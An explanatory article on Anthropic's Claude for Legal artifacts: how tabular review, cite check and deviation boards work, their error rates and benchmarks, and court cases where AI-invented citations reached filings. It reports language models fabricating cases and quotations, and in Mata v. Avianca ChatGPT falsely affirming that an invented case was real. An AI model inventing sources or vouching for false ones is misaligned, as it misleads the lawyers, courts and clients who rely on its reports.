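# Citation checking, regulation mapping and artifacts in Anthropic's Claude for Legal

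## What Anthropic released in October 2026

Claude for Legal is a set of tools for lawyers that run on Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. Claude learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it, so it can read a contract, answer questions about it and draft a reply. On 28 October 2026, Anthropic added to Claude for Legal a gallery of ready-made tools, which it calls artifacts. One checks the citations in a legal document against their sources, and another maps upcoming regulations on a timeline. Four more compare laws, review contracts and keep track of a legal team's open work.

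An artifact is an interactive tool inside Claude, such as a table, tracker or dashboard, that a team can adapt and share. The feature predates the legal gallery, and people also use it for slide decks and designs. The legal versions are for law firms and companies' in-house legal teams. Anthropic built them, according to *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026), because legal teams' most common requests since May had been for simpler setup and easier ways to work with colleagues. Each artifact therefore opens with a worked example, so that lawyers can see the finished result before they add their documents. They can then share the tool with other departments or with outside clients and partners. Anthropic designed the artifacts with input from in-house teams, legal technology companies and law firms, including Foley & Lardner and Goodwin.

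### The six artifacts

Cite check compares a legal document with its sources and flags quotations that do not match, wrong page numbers and sources that do not support the claim. The jurisdiction survey matrix is a table comparing the rules on one legal topic, such as notifying people of a data breach, across states or countries. The regulatory horizon scan puts upcoming regulations on a timeline, based on what a company does and where it operates, and ranks them by likely impact.

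The remaining three deal with a team's own papers. Tabular review builds a table from a set of contracts and shows the terms a lawyer asks about, for instance severance pay or non-compete clauses, with links to the exact language. The playbook deviation board checks contracts against the terms a company normally uses, picks out every clause that departs from them and passes it to whoever can approve an exception. The matter board turns engagement letters, emails or spreadsheets into one board of open matters, with the owner, next step and next deadline for each. ("Matter" is the lawyer's word for any single piece of work, whether a lawsuit or a lease; an engagement letter sets out the terms on which a client hires a lawyer.)

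A playbook is an organisation's written standard terms and the fallbacks it will accept. A software company's playbook might cap the company's liability to a customer at one year's fees, allow two years' fees if the customer insists, and require the general counsel's approval for anything higher. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude for legal teams*, the deviation board marks every clause as standard, fallback, deviation or missing. In the example, a cap of two years' fees would count as a fallback and a cap of five years' fees as a deviation. The page also describes a legal intake tool that answers colleagues' routine questions from guidance the lawyers have approved and passes everything else to the right lawyer.

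In all of them, the lawyer supplies the documents and sources, Claude makes a first pass, and the lawyer judges the result.

### Citations, grounding and the two kinds of error

Lawyers support a statement about the law with a citation, a reference to the case, statute or document it rests on. For example, *Miranda v. Arizona*, 384 U.S. 436, 444 (1966) refers to a case that begins on page 436 of volume 384 of the United States Reports, the official record of the Supreme Court's decisions. The number 444 is the pinpoint citation, the page where the reader should find the point at issue, here the Court's summary of its rule on police questioning.

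All three faults that cite check looks for could occur in that one reference. A brief might quote page 444 but drop a word. It might quote the passage correctly but cite page 454. Or the quotation and page number might both be right, but the passage might not support the brief's claim, as it would not if the lawyer had cited *Miranda* for a rule about searching cars. Software that has the right page can find the first two faults by comparing text. The third is harder to detect because it depends on what the passage means, and competent lawyers often argue in court about whether a passage supports a claim.

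Accuracy also depends on whether the software has the right source. A language model can answer from memory, meaning the patterns it learned in training, or from documents it has just retrieved. Engineers call the second method grounding. A model that works from memory can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that no court decided, or a quotation that no judge wrote. Grounding reduces that risk and makes the sources traceable. Anthropic says that every answer or output in the legal artifacts links to a source that a lawyer can open and read. The link makes checking quicker, but it does not guarantee that Claude understood the passage, and Claude cannot link to a document it failed to find.

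A checking tool can miss a faulty citation or falsely flag a correct one. Suppose a brief contains sixty citations, four of them faulty, and the tool flags nine, including three of the faulty ones. It has made one miss and six false flags. The missed error may reach a judge. Reviewing the false flags takes someone half an hour, and if every brief brings as many, that person may stop reading flags carefully. Judging such a tool requires both rates, because a useless tool that flagged all sixty citations would have no misses, and one that flagged none would have no false flags.

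The same two errors occur elsewhere in the gallery. A miss on the deviation board is an unusual clause marked as standard, and a miss on the horizon scan is a regulation missing from the timeline. A missing regulation is harder to notice than a wrong citation, which is on the page for a suspicious reader to look up.

### From one plugin to a gallery

Anthropic entered legal work through Claude Cowork, an office tool it introduced in January 2026. Cowork carries out multi-step tasks in a user's file folders and web browser, whereas an ordinary chatbot only replies with text. On 30 January, Anthropic let users extend Cowork with plugins, which are bundles of instructions and connections that fit Claude to one kind of work, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude Cowork plugins to help users automate more tasks* (2026) reported that day. Anthropic's accompanying post, *Personalizzare Cowork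 con i plugin*, introduced eleven of the company's own plugins for sales, finance, marketing and other jobs. The post described the legal plugin in one line, as a tool to review documents, flag risks and track compliance.

Most later accounts, including Anthropic's own, date this first legal plugin to February, when it drew attention from lawyers and investors and the shares of several legal publishers fell. LawSites' *Anthropic's Legal Plugin for Claude Cowork May Be the Opening Salvo* (2026) listed its tasks as contract review, sorting non-disclosure agreements, compliance checks, briefings and templated replies, and noted Anthropic's warning that licensed attorneys should review its output. Allens' *AI and the legal profession* (2026), published by the law firm, called it a starter kit. But the plugin could already compare a contract with a playbook, spot the departures and draft a redline,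 a marked-up version showing proposed changes. The later deviation board built on the same idea.

Claude for Legal followed on 12 May 2026, with twelve plugins and more than twenty connectors. Nine plugins covered practice areas: commercial, corporate, employment, privacy, product, regulatory, intellectual property, litigation and AI governance. Two served law students and legal clinics, and the last helped users find and install add-ons that other people had written. LawSites' *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal* (2026) called the release "considerably more substantial" than February's because Anthropic was now naming specific practice areas as targets.

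A connector lets Claude read from, and sometimes act in, another program or database. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), listed connectors to iManage and NetDocuments, where many firms keep their files; to the contract systems Docusign and Ironclad; and to collections of case law such as Midpage and the Free Law Project's CourtListener. Through the connector to Datasite, for example, which hosts the confidential document rooms that companies use in mergers, Claude can set up folders and invite users.

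All of these connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that defines how an AI model requests data or actions from an outside program and what form the program's response takes. Because the standard is shared, the owner of a database can build one connector that works with any AI product that follows the protocol, instead of a separate one for each model. Grounding also depends on these connectors, because Claude can only answer from a court opinion or a signed contract if it has a way to retrieve the document.

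Plugins, connectors and artifacts overlap enough to be confusing. For example, an employment lawyer might want to know which of two hundred executive contracts contain a non-compete clause. A connector fetches the contracts from the firm's files. An employment plugin supplies instructions on how such a lawyer works, including the house style. The artifact is the table that appears on the screen, which the lawyer can correct, add a column to and send to a colleague.

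By October, Anthropic had added more than sixty legal connectors since the May launch, including Bloomberg Law, a research and news service, and Filevine, which makes case management software. The artifacts in the October gallery mostly repackaged existing abilities. The regulatory plugin released in May already monitored new rules and tracked their comment deadlines, and the litigation plugin released that month kept a portfolio of matters. An earlier connector to the research service Descrybe could already verify quotations.

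That fits the two requests. Anthropic is the only source for what its customers asked, but its earlier releases make the account easy to believe. In Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Legal Launches, May Reshape the Legal Tech World*, Mark Pike, the Anthropic lawyer who leads the product, recalled often telling customers not to use the first plugin "out of the box", because it worked best once they had added their own playbooks. The May plugins addressed this with a setup interview, in which Claude asks about a team's playbook, approval chain, appetite for risk and house style. That is quicker than writing instructions from scratch, but a lawyer still has to answer questions before seeing any result. An artifact that opens on a finished example lets the lawyer see a result first.

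Working with colleagues had been awkward because, when Anthropic introduced plugins in January, it stored each one on the user's own computer. It promised better sharing across an organisation in the following weeks. According to Anthropic's *Use plugins in Claude*, plugins now belong to a user's account, and colleagues on the business plans can share them. A shared matter board is still closer to what a legal team needs from its software than a shared plugin, because it gives everyone the same list of deadlines instead of a set of instructions to run.

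### Plans and prices

Anthropic published the October announcement under Claude Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, but Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* lists artifacts on every plan, including the free one. Only paying customers can connect an artifact to other programs or store data in it between sessions. A lawyer on the free plan can therefore make an artifact in a chat, but needs a paid plan for a matter board that draws on the firm's own systems.

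The table lists those rules alongside the prices in AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing* (2026), a third-party guide. Anthropic states on its own price page that its prices exclude tax and may change at its discretion.

| Plan | Price per month | Create artifacts in a chat | Connect apps and store data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Yes | No |
| Pro | $20 | Yes | Yes |
| Max | $100 | Yes | Yes |
| Ultra | $200 | Yes | Yes |
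| Team | $25 or $125 per seat ($20 or $100 if billed annually) | Yes | Yes |
| Enterprise | From $20 per seat, plus usage | Yes | Yes |

These are prices for Claude as a whole. When Artificial Lawyer asked in May whether the legal offering would have a separate charge, Pike said the connectors and practice-area plugins were open to all paid Claude customers. The seat price may be only part of the bill. On Enterprise, the cost rises with use, so reviewing several thousand contracts adds to it. Some connectors also depend on a relationship with another company. The connector to Consilio, which manages documents for litigation, returns only what the user already has the right to see, and one of the two from The L Suite, a network of in-house lawyers, is for its members.

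## How a legal artifact works

An artifact opens in its own window beside the chat, and the user can return to it from any later conversation. If a lawyer instead asked in an ordinary chat which of a company's contracts forbid a transfer to a new owner, the reply would be text inside that conversation, and a colleague who wanted to add a question would have to start again from a copy. According to Anthropic, Claude makes an artifact when the content stands on its own and the user is likely to edit it or use it again. On a paid plan, an artifact can store up to 25,000 records or 100 megabytes by default, whichever comes first.

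Besides connectors, a plugin contains skills and subagents, according to *Claude for the legal industry*, Anthropic's May 2026 guide for law firms and legal departments. A skill is a written procedure for one task, such as reviewing a non-disclosure agreement, and simple skills contain no code. A subagent is a separate run of Claude that does one narrow job, such as extracting a clause, and reports back to the main run. A plugin has no window of its own, but installing one changes how Claude goes about a task. With Anthropic's first legal plugin, for instance, a lawyer types "/review-contract" and gets back a review with green, yellow and red flags and suggested redlines, according to the company's *Legal* page. An artifact, by contrast, is a finished tool that a colleague in sales can use without knowing any commands.

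### From the sample to the lawyer's own contracts

Tabular review is the easiest artifact to follow from start to finish. The lawyer replaces the sample with a set of agreements, by attaching the files or having Claude fetch them through a connector. Claude builds a table with one row per agreement and one column per question, proposes some of the questions, and flags answers that look risky. The lawyer can add a column to ask another question about every agreement at once. The lawyer then checks the answers against the linked passages, corrects any errors, and shares the table.

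The first time an artifact needs another program, Claude lists the programs and operations the artifact will use and asks the lawyer to approve them. The lawyer can switch off any single operation, and the choice carries over to later uses of that artifact. A firm's administrators can set each operation to "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked", but an artifact cannot use an operation that needs a person's approval every time. If a firm chose "needs approval" for every retrieval from its document store, tabular review could not fetch anything from there, and the firm's lawyers would have to attach the files by hand.

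### What passes through a connector

Under the Model Context Protocol, Claude's software first requests a list of the other program's tools, which are operations such as searching for a document or opening one. Each entry gives the tool's name, the inputs it expects and usually a description in plain words. Claude picks a tool and sends a call containing the tool's name and inputs. In the example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation, a call to a tool named "get_weather" with the input "New York" returns a few lines of text with the temperature and sky conditions.

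A call to a law firm's document store has the same form. It might include the name of a search tool and the query "supply agreement 2024". The reply might contain the text of an agreement, a link to the file, the file itself or an error message.

The owner of a research database receives the words that Claude searches for, and those words may reveal what a client is worried about. The protocol recommends, but does not require, that an application show the user these inputs before sending them, so that a malicious or careless call does not leak data. Anthropic also collects the inputs and replies, but it does not train models on those from Team and Enterprise customers. The program that receives the request processes it on its own systems. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 connectors call external AI*, an analysis by a security company, warns that some of these programs pass the data to another AI service.

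A table can have gaps because of two limits on what Claude can retrieve. First, Claude normally has the same permissions as the person using it, so if a junior lawyer cannot open a folder in the document store, Claude cannot either. The agreements in that folder will be missing from the table, and the lawyer may have no reason to suspect it. Second, as of May 2026, a single reply from the document store could hold at most 25,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), or roughly 19,000 English words. Most leases would fit, but a long loan agreement might not. Claude would then have to fetch the agreement in pieces, and would miss any clause in a piece it did not fetch.

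### How Claude fills the table

In May, Anthropic released a corporate plugin that does the same job as the artifact, and published the plugin's instructions. These instructions, called *tabular-review*, describe in detail how Anthropic thinks Claude should do this work, though the artifact may not follow them exactly.

Claude first sets the form of the answers in each column, which can be an exact quotation, a date, a length of time, a sum of money, a number or a choice from a fixed list. For a question about assignment, which is the transfer of a contract to someone else, the choices might be "silent", "consent required", "consent not to be unreasonably withheld", "freely assignable" and "assignable to affiliates". Claude uses free text only as a last resort, because the wording varies from row to row and a lawyer can't sort or compare the answers. Claude then tries the questions on three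 to five documents. If most of the answers in a column come back unclear, the question was probably ambiguous, and rewriting it at this stage takes less work than rewriting it after a full run.

In the full run, a separate subagent reads the whole of each document. Many AI systems instead search a document for the few passages that seem relevant and read only those, which is faster but can miss the one that matters. For every question, the subagent returns an answer, a supporting quote and the quote's location. It must copy the quote character for character. If it cannot find a supporting quote, for instance because a scan is illegible, it must mark the cell for human review.

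Claude must not leave a cell blank. It must record whether the agreement lacks the clause, the clause is unclear, or a person needs to decide. A buyer's lawyer would treat a contract that does not mention assignment differently from one with an ambiguous assignment clause, and a blank cell would hide the difference.

Claude then checks each column for inconsistencies. If 195 agreements require consent to an assignment and five allow it freely, Claude rechecks those five, which may be real exceptions or mistakes. It also reopens a random sample of the documents and compares the stored quotations with the originals. The sample is at least three to five rows per column, or a tenth of the rows if that is more. If even one quotation is false, Claude checks the whole column.

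In a table of 40 agreements, the sample might be only four rows. If one quotation in a column were false, four random rows would have a one in ten chance of including it. The comparison also cannot detect an accurate quotation that Claude has misunderstood. In its instructions, Anthropic describes every cell as "a lead, not a finding", and the finished spreadsheet has an empty "Verified" column for each question, which the lawyer fills in while checking.

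### Forty agreements and six questions

In an invented example, a manufacturer is about to buy a smaller rival, and its lawyer puts the rival's 40 supply agreements through tabular review. The lawyer has six questions about each agreement: who the supplier is, when the agreement ends, how much notice it requires, what caps the supplier's liability, whether the rival can assign it, and whether a change in the rival's ownership lets the supplier terminate. The resulting table has 240 cells.

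If Claude gets 98% of the cells right, about five of the 240 will be wrong. Assuming the errors are independent, the chance that all six answers about one agreement are right is 0.98^6, or about 89%. About 11% of the agreements, or four or five of them, will therefore contain at least one error. The chance that the whole table is free of errors is less than 1%.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. One badly scanned agreement might account for all five, leaving the other 39 rows correct. An ambiguous question would instead cause five errors in one column, each in a different agreement. Errors in one column are easier to fix, because the lawyer can reword the question and run that column again.

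The overall accuracy figure can also hide the most important error. Suppose only four of the 40 agreements let the supplier terminate if the rival changes ownership, and Claude overlooks one of them. It has answered 39 of 40 correctly in that column, or 97.5%, but has missed a quarter of the clauses that could leave the buyer without a supplier. Claude could even have scored 90% by answering "no" for every agreement without reading any.

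### What a source link can catch

The links are most useful for catching misreadings. If Claude has entered "consent required" for an agreement and the linked sentence goes on to say that the supplier may not unreasonably withhold its consent, the lawyer sees the mistake at once. Checking all 240 cells at a minute each would take four hours, compared with twenty hours to read 40 agreements at half an hour each.

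Links are much less useful for catching a clause that Claude overlooked, because there is no passage to open. In the invented example, the fourth termination right might not appear under "Termination". Contracts sometimes define "assignment" to include a change of control, so a rule about transferring the contract also applies when someone buys the company. If Claude misses that definition, it will record that the agreement has no change-of-control clause. The same can happen when the clause is in a later amendment that nobody put in the folder.

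A lawyer who opened every link in the table would still miss this error, which is in one of the 37 cells in that column where Claude found nothing. The other 36 are right. The only sure check is to read those agreements. A quicker one is to search them for words such as "control", "ownership" and "merger", or to add a column that rewords the question, though the same model may well overlook the same clause twice. Lawyers with little time may do better to check the cells where Claude found nothing than those with a quotation attached.

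### Sharing the result

The lawyer can let others view the table, comment on it or edit it. According to Anthropic's *Share artifacts*, people who open an artifact use their own connections to other programs, not those of the person who made it. A colleague who lacks access to one of the sources gets an error message in that part of the artifact. People invited from outside the organisation can see the artifact, but the parts that rely on Claude or connectors do not work for them. An outside client could therefore read the 40 rows but probably could not ask a seventh question. Anthropic also offers settings meant to support ethical walls, the barriers that keep one client's information from lawyers who must not see it.

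### Clauses, matters and questions from colleagues

The playbook deviation board shows each clause next to the organisation's own position and labels it standard, fallback, deviation or missing. "Missing" is the hardest label to apply, and an absent clause can be as serious as a bad one. For example, a supply contract with no cap on liability exposes the supplier to unlimited claims, but it contains no sentence that would alert a hurried reader. To apply the label correctly, Claude has to establish that nothing in the contract deals with the point, and source links help least with this task.

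Different exceptions can go to different approvers. A finance director might approve unusual payment terms, for example, while the general counsel decides on liability. This routing makes a missed deviation worse than a false flag. If Claude wrongly flags a standard clause, an approver dismisses it in a minute. But a deviation marked as standard goes to no approver, so only the lawyer who reviews the whole board might still notice it.

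The labels are also only as good as the playbook. Provectus' *How We Scaled Claude Across Our Legal Team* recounts how two of the technology company's lawyers had Claude review the same non-disclosure agreement. Claude labeled one clause green for one lawyer and yellow for the other, because one of them was using rules pasted into Claude's instructions months earlier. A shared board can prevent this if everyone uses the same playbook and someone keeps it up to date.

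On the matter board, Claude sorts a team's open matters by stage and flags hearings, expiring offers and limitation dates (the last days a client can bring a claim). A lawyer can check any date on the board against the letter it came from. A hearing mentioned only in an email that Claude never received will not appear on the board, so a firm would be unwise to give up its existing court calendar.

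Artifacts can store data privately for each user or share it among all users, and the person who builds the artifact decides which. The board needs shared storage, because with private storage two lawyers could each tick off a task on the same matter without seeing what the other had done.

Anthropic describes the legal intake tool as "one front door" to the legal department. Lawyers first give the tool their approved guidance and a list of who handles what. A colleague might then ask whether a salesperson may sign a customer's standard non-disclosure agreement, and get an answer straight away. If a question goes to a lawyer instead, the tool shows whether the request is on time, at risk, late or waiting for more information from the colleague.

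With this artifact, unlike the others, the colleague may act on an answer from Claude that no lawyer has read. The lawyers therefore control the answers by writing guidance beforehand and deciding which questions count as routine. The danger is an unusual question that looks routine, such as one about a seemingly standard agreement that bans hiring the other side's staff.

Anthropic's legal department is more cautious with two similar tools described in its May guide. In one, employees who want to take on outside work fill in a form, Claude asks for any missing details and recommends a decision, and a lawyer approves it. In the other, Claude checks marketing drafts for problems such as exaggerated claims before staff submit them, but lawyers still read every blog post. Anthropic reports that this cut the turnaround from two or three days to 24 hours, which suggests a team can save much of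 the time without giving up the final check.

### Tests of AI on contract work

The most widely quoted scores come from Harvey, which sells law firms AI software that uses Claude. Its BigLaw Bench tests models on tasks based on the work of large law firms and gives partial credit for each element of a good answer. Harvey designs and runs the test, and also sells access to the models it ranks. Anthropic promoted the May launch with a score of 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, which ComplexDiscovery's *Claude for Legal arrives, and the legal AI stack gets re-segmented overnight* attributes to Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg. Harvey (2026) announced in June that Claude Fable 5 had set a new record, and Blockchain News' *Anthropic Fable 5 launches in Harvey* put the score at 93.4%.

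Harvey's other test, the Legal Agent Benchmark, is much stricter. A model must complete a long piece of legal work, and passes only if the work meets every requirement. Claude Fable 5 scored 13.3%, which was also a record.

The analysis firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the Legal Agent Benchmark in July and published both kinds of score. Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the individual criteria but fully passed only 14.2% of the tasks. Thirteen of the 28 models fully passed none. The two scores differ for the same reason that the cell and row scores differ in the invented example. If every task had 30 independent criteria, a model that met each one 93.6% of the time would meet all of them on about 14% of tasks. One omission is enough to fail a task, so a failed draft can still be useful, but a lawyer has to find the omission.

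Later results are harder to compare because they come from different versions of the test. Artificial Analysis has since revised its version with Harvey's help, and a panel of three AI models now grades the work and penalises invented facts. The best score on this version is 20.8%, by OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2. Vals AI, another company that tests models, runs a different version, on which the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 5% in November and ranked 37th. Because scores depend so much on the details of the test, this low score does not prove that Claude has become worse at legal work.

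Models do far better on short questions. LegalBench is an academic collection of legal reasoning tasks. Some involve identifying the type of clause in a contract passage, which is close to filling in a single cell. In Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first in October with 88.56%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Vals AI does not sell legal software, so this is the most independent of the scores. If the artifact's cells were right only 88.56% of the time, the invented table would have about 27 errors instead of five, and roughly half its rows would contain at least one. The comparison is loose, because LegalBench covers many tasks besides contracts and its questions come without a playbook or a lawyer's instructions.

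Microsoft's Legal Agent, which reviews and redlines contracts in Word, spent six months in an early-access programme before the company launched Copilot for Legal in October. According to Ambrogi's *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (2026), Microsoft reported that more than 1,800 users had generated nearly 100,000 edits and kept about seven in ten. The company's internal evaluations rated more than 85% of the edits as relevant, but it released no independent benchmark results.

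Those totals average about 55 edits per user over half a year, so many users were probably trying the tool out on a few contracts. The share of edits they kept does not measure accuracy, because a lawyer may reject a correct edit if the client does not care about the point, or keep a poor one in a hurry. It also leaves out edits that the software should have suggested but did not.

Anthropic's guide for firms has a similar weakness. It recommends judging a trial by the time saved and by how often lawyers keep Claude's draft without much rewriting, but neither measures how often Claude overlooks a clause. A firm could test this by running tabular review on the contracts from a finished deal, which its lawyers have already read in full, and counting the clauses they found that Claude missed.

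## False citations in court filings and who answers for them

A false citation in a court filing goes on the public record, whereas a mistake in a contract table usually stays between a firm and its client. The other side has good reason to look for errors in the filing, and a judge can punish the lawyer who signed it.

### How a model invents a case

A language model writes one token at a time, picking from those that its training makes likely to come next. American case citations all follow the same pattern, so a model trained on a great many of them can reproduce the format reliably. It can probably also reproduce the correct citation for *Miranda*, which many documents discuss, but not the one for an obscure ruling on airline injuries. If a lawyer asks for a case on an obscure point, the model may still produce plausible names and numbers, and it can't check them against a law library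 unless it has a way to search one.

The best-known invented case is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which ChatGPT cited as 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The airline, the court and volume 925 of the Federal Reporter exist, but page 1339 is part of an unrelated decision by a different court.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Even as hallucinations show up in legal filings*, describes grounding as Anthropic's answer to false citations. Grounding should help most with invented cases. A model can still misquote or misunderstand an opinion even when it has the right text to work from, and a model that only tidies a lawyer's text can introduce an error into a correct citation.

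### Four kinds of error

An invented case is the easiest error to expose, because a search for it finds nothing. But a false citation can also closely resemble a real one. A federal judge in Oregon wrote that one case cited in a filing "is totally fake" and another "is almost real", according to ABA Journal's *Apparent AI errors snag BigLaw firm*.

An invented quotation is harder to catch when the cited case is real, because a search will find the case and only someone who reads the opinion will see that the words are missing. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court checked a government lawyer's citations and found that several real opinions did not contain the statements he had attributed to them.

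In the same filing, the lawyer cited pages 295 and 296 of a real 2018 appeals court opinion that ends on page 295. Lawyers mistyped page numbers long before AI, so an error like this proves little by itself, but it can be a sign that nobody opened the source.

In the remaining kind of false citation, the case is real and correctly cited but does not support the claim. Lawyers often disagree in good faith about whether a case supports a claim, so a court that punishes such errors needs a threshold. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* sets it at a statement of law "not reasonably related" to the case cited for it. The notice also covers invented facts.

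One brief can contain several of these errors. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission*, the judges found at least 15 invented cases, at least nine invented quotations and inaccurate descriptions of real cases, according to the excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026).

### Mata v. Avianca, 2023

*Varghese* came from a lawsuit by Roberto Mata, who said he was hurt on an Avianca flight. The airline asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim. Mata's lawyers had only a limited subscription for researching federal cases, so one of them, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT instead. The resulting brief, which a colleague signed, cited at least six decisions that Avianca's lawyers could not find because they did not exist.

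Judge P. Kevin Castel told Mata's lawyers to produce the opinions. They filed what looked like copies, but ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT, which had invented *Varghese*, whether the case was real, and it wrongly said yes.

On 22 June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to write to their client and to each judge named on a false opinion. The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. In his entry on *Mata*, Charlotin notes that Castel punished the lawyers both for the original error and for standing by it after others questioned it.

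### Anthropic's own citation, 2025

Anthropic's lawyers made a subtler mistake two years later. Music publishers had sued the company for using song lyrics to train Claude, and the two sides disagreed about how many of Claude's conversations Anthropic should hand over as a sample. In a statement to the court on sample sizes, an Anthropic data scientist cited an article in the academic journal *The American Statistician*. In May 2025 the publishers' lawyers told the judge that the article did not exist and that Claude had probably invented it.

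The article did exist. Ivana Dukanovic of Latham & Watkins, the firm defending Anthropic, told the court in a declaration on 15 May that she had given Claude a link to the article and asked it to format the citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The firm's manual check missed these mistakes, along with wording errors Claude had introduced into other citations. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck the paragraph that relied on the article and wrote that the error undermined the credibility of the whole statement in which it appeared.

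Claude was asked to format a citation, not to do legal research. Formatting seems like a clerical job, and a lawyer may be less suspicious of the result than of a case the model has suggested. The link in the citation worked, so anyone who clicked it and compared the titles would have seen the mistake.

### Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prominent firms, filed an emergency motion in New York on 9 April 2026 for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. It sought relief under Chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets American courts assist with a foreign insolvency. Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, found that the motion misquoted the Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist (Legal Cheek, 2026).

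Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn on 18 April to apologise for errors that included AI hallucinations, and attached a list of them. He had already telephoned Boies Schiller to thank its lawyers and apologise, according to Carrier Management (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell also reviewed its other filings in the case.

Unlike Mata's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell had money, research subscriptions and AI policies. Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* quotes Dietderich's description of the firm's "comprehensive policies and training requirements" on AI. Neither these measures nor the firm's ordinary review of the motion caught the errors. A policy requiring citation checks works only if someone does them, and an emergency motion leaves little time.

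### The Oregon winery case

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* began as a family quarrel over a winery in southern Oregon. Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers in 2021, seeking $12.6 million. Stephen Brigandi, a California lawyer, represented her for free. He had no licence in Oregon, so a local lawyer, Timothy Murphy, joined the case.

Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, sets out the sequence in *Oregon AI Sanction*, its account of the court orders. A brief in January 2025 cited two cases that did not exist, and another on 4 April cited seven more. The brothers' lawyers pointed out the first two that same day. On 2 May, Brigandi's side filed a third brief that cited six more invented cases and attributed false quotations to seven real cases and a standard legal reference work.

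Later that month the plaintiffs filed amended briefs that left out the invented cases but kept, without citation, the statements of law that had depended on them. In one place they changed an invented quotation only by removing its quotation marks. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke wrote on 12 December 2025, "Rather than a correction, Mr. Brigandi attempted a coverup." ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reported that he called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume".

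Clarke took his fine amounts from *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, which the Oregon Court of Appeals had decided nine days earlier. In that case, Chief Judge Lagesen (2025) addressed a brief full of invented law, and the court set fines of $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. Brigandi therefore owed $15,500 for fifteen false citations and eight false quotations. In March 2026, Clarke added $94,704.38 of the brothers' legal fees, assigning 85% to Brigandi and 15% to Murphy, which brought the total to $110,204.38.

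He explained that a fixed price might not deter anyone, since "attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living". A lawyer who charges $500 an hour and skips six hours of checking saves $3,000 of time, enough to pay for six invented cases at the Oregon rate. Opponents will also not catch every fake citation.

Clarke imposed the heaviest penalty on the client, Couvrette, by permanently dismissing her claims. He relied on unrebutted evidence that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. Brigandi told the court in July 2026 that he never used AI. By then Clarke had ordered him to explain why he should not be held in contempt for not paying the fine. The plaintiffs have appealed later rulings in the case.

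Murphy said he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit" the briefs. Clarke accepted that local counsel do not usually have to check every citation. But the district's rules require them to participate meaningfully in the case, and Murphy had chosen to exercise no oversight.

### How many filings

In all four episodes, the opposing lawyers found the error. A false citation may never be discovered if the other side doesn't check, so any count of known cases is a minimum.

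Charlotin's count is the most widely used. According to Vaquill AI, it included 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The total was 1,455 in mid-May, so Charlotin added about five cases a day between those dates. He said in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that he started the list because he was teaching students about AI's errors and had no figures to give them. He has since built a commercial reference checker from it, so he has some stake in the problem getting attention, though each entry is based on a court's decision.

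Charlotin counts a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He also counts some decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged. His total is therefore not the number of punishments, and it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI.

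Hicks (2026) noted in November, in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, that most entries worldwide involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill AI's count of the American entries shows how fast the number involving lawyers has been growing.

| US entries, to 10 October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Self-represented litigants | 885 |
| Lawyers, all years | 587 |
| Lawyers, 2023 | 4 |
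| Lawyers, 2024 | 14 |
| Lawyers, 2025 | 207 |
| Lawyers, 2026 so far | 361 |

Of the 587 entries for lawyers, 116, or about a fifth, record a professional sanction. Among the 158 that list a monetary amount, the median was $3,000. The Oregon total was more than 36 times that.

Invented citations were the most common error in the database up to mid-December 2025, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). Misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. The ranking probably reflects how easily each error is detected as much as how often AI makes it. A judge can establish in minutes that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to decide whether a lawyer has misrepresented it.

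Only 117 of the lawyers' entries name the tool. About 57 mention ChatGPT or one of its models, 14 mention Claude, and 30 to 40 mention products sold specifically to lawyers, so legal products produce false citations as well as general chatbots. Ranking the tools by accuracy would require knowing how many lawyers use each one.

### The duty to check

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 requires a lawyer, or a litigant without one, to sign every brief and written motion they file in a federal civil case. The signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the signer believes the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel applied this rule in *Mata*, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". A federal appeals court held in *Park v. Kim* that lawyers must at least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities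 they rely on.

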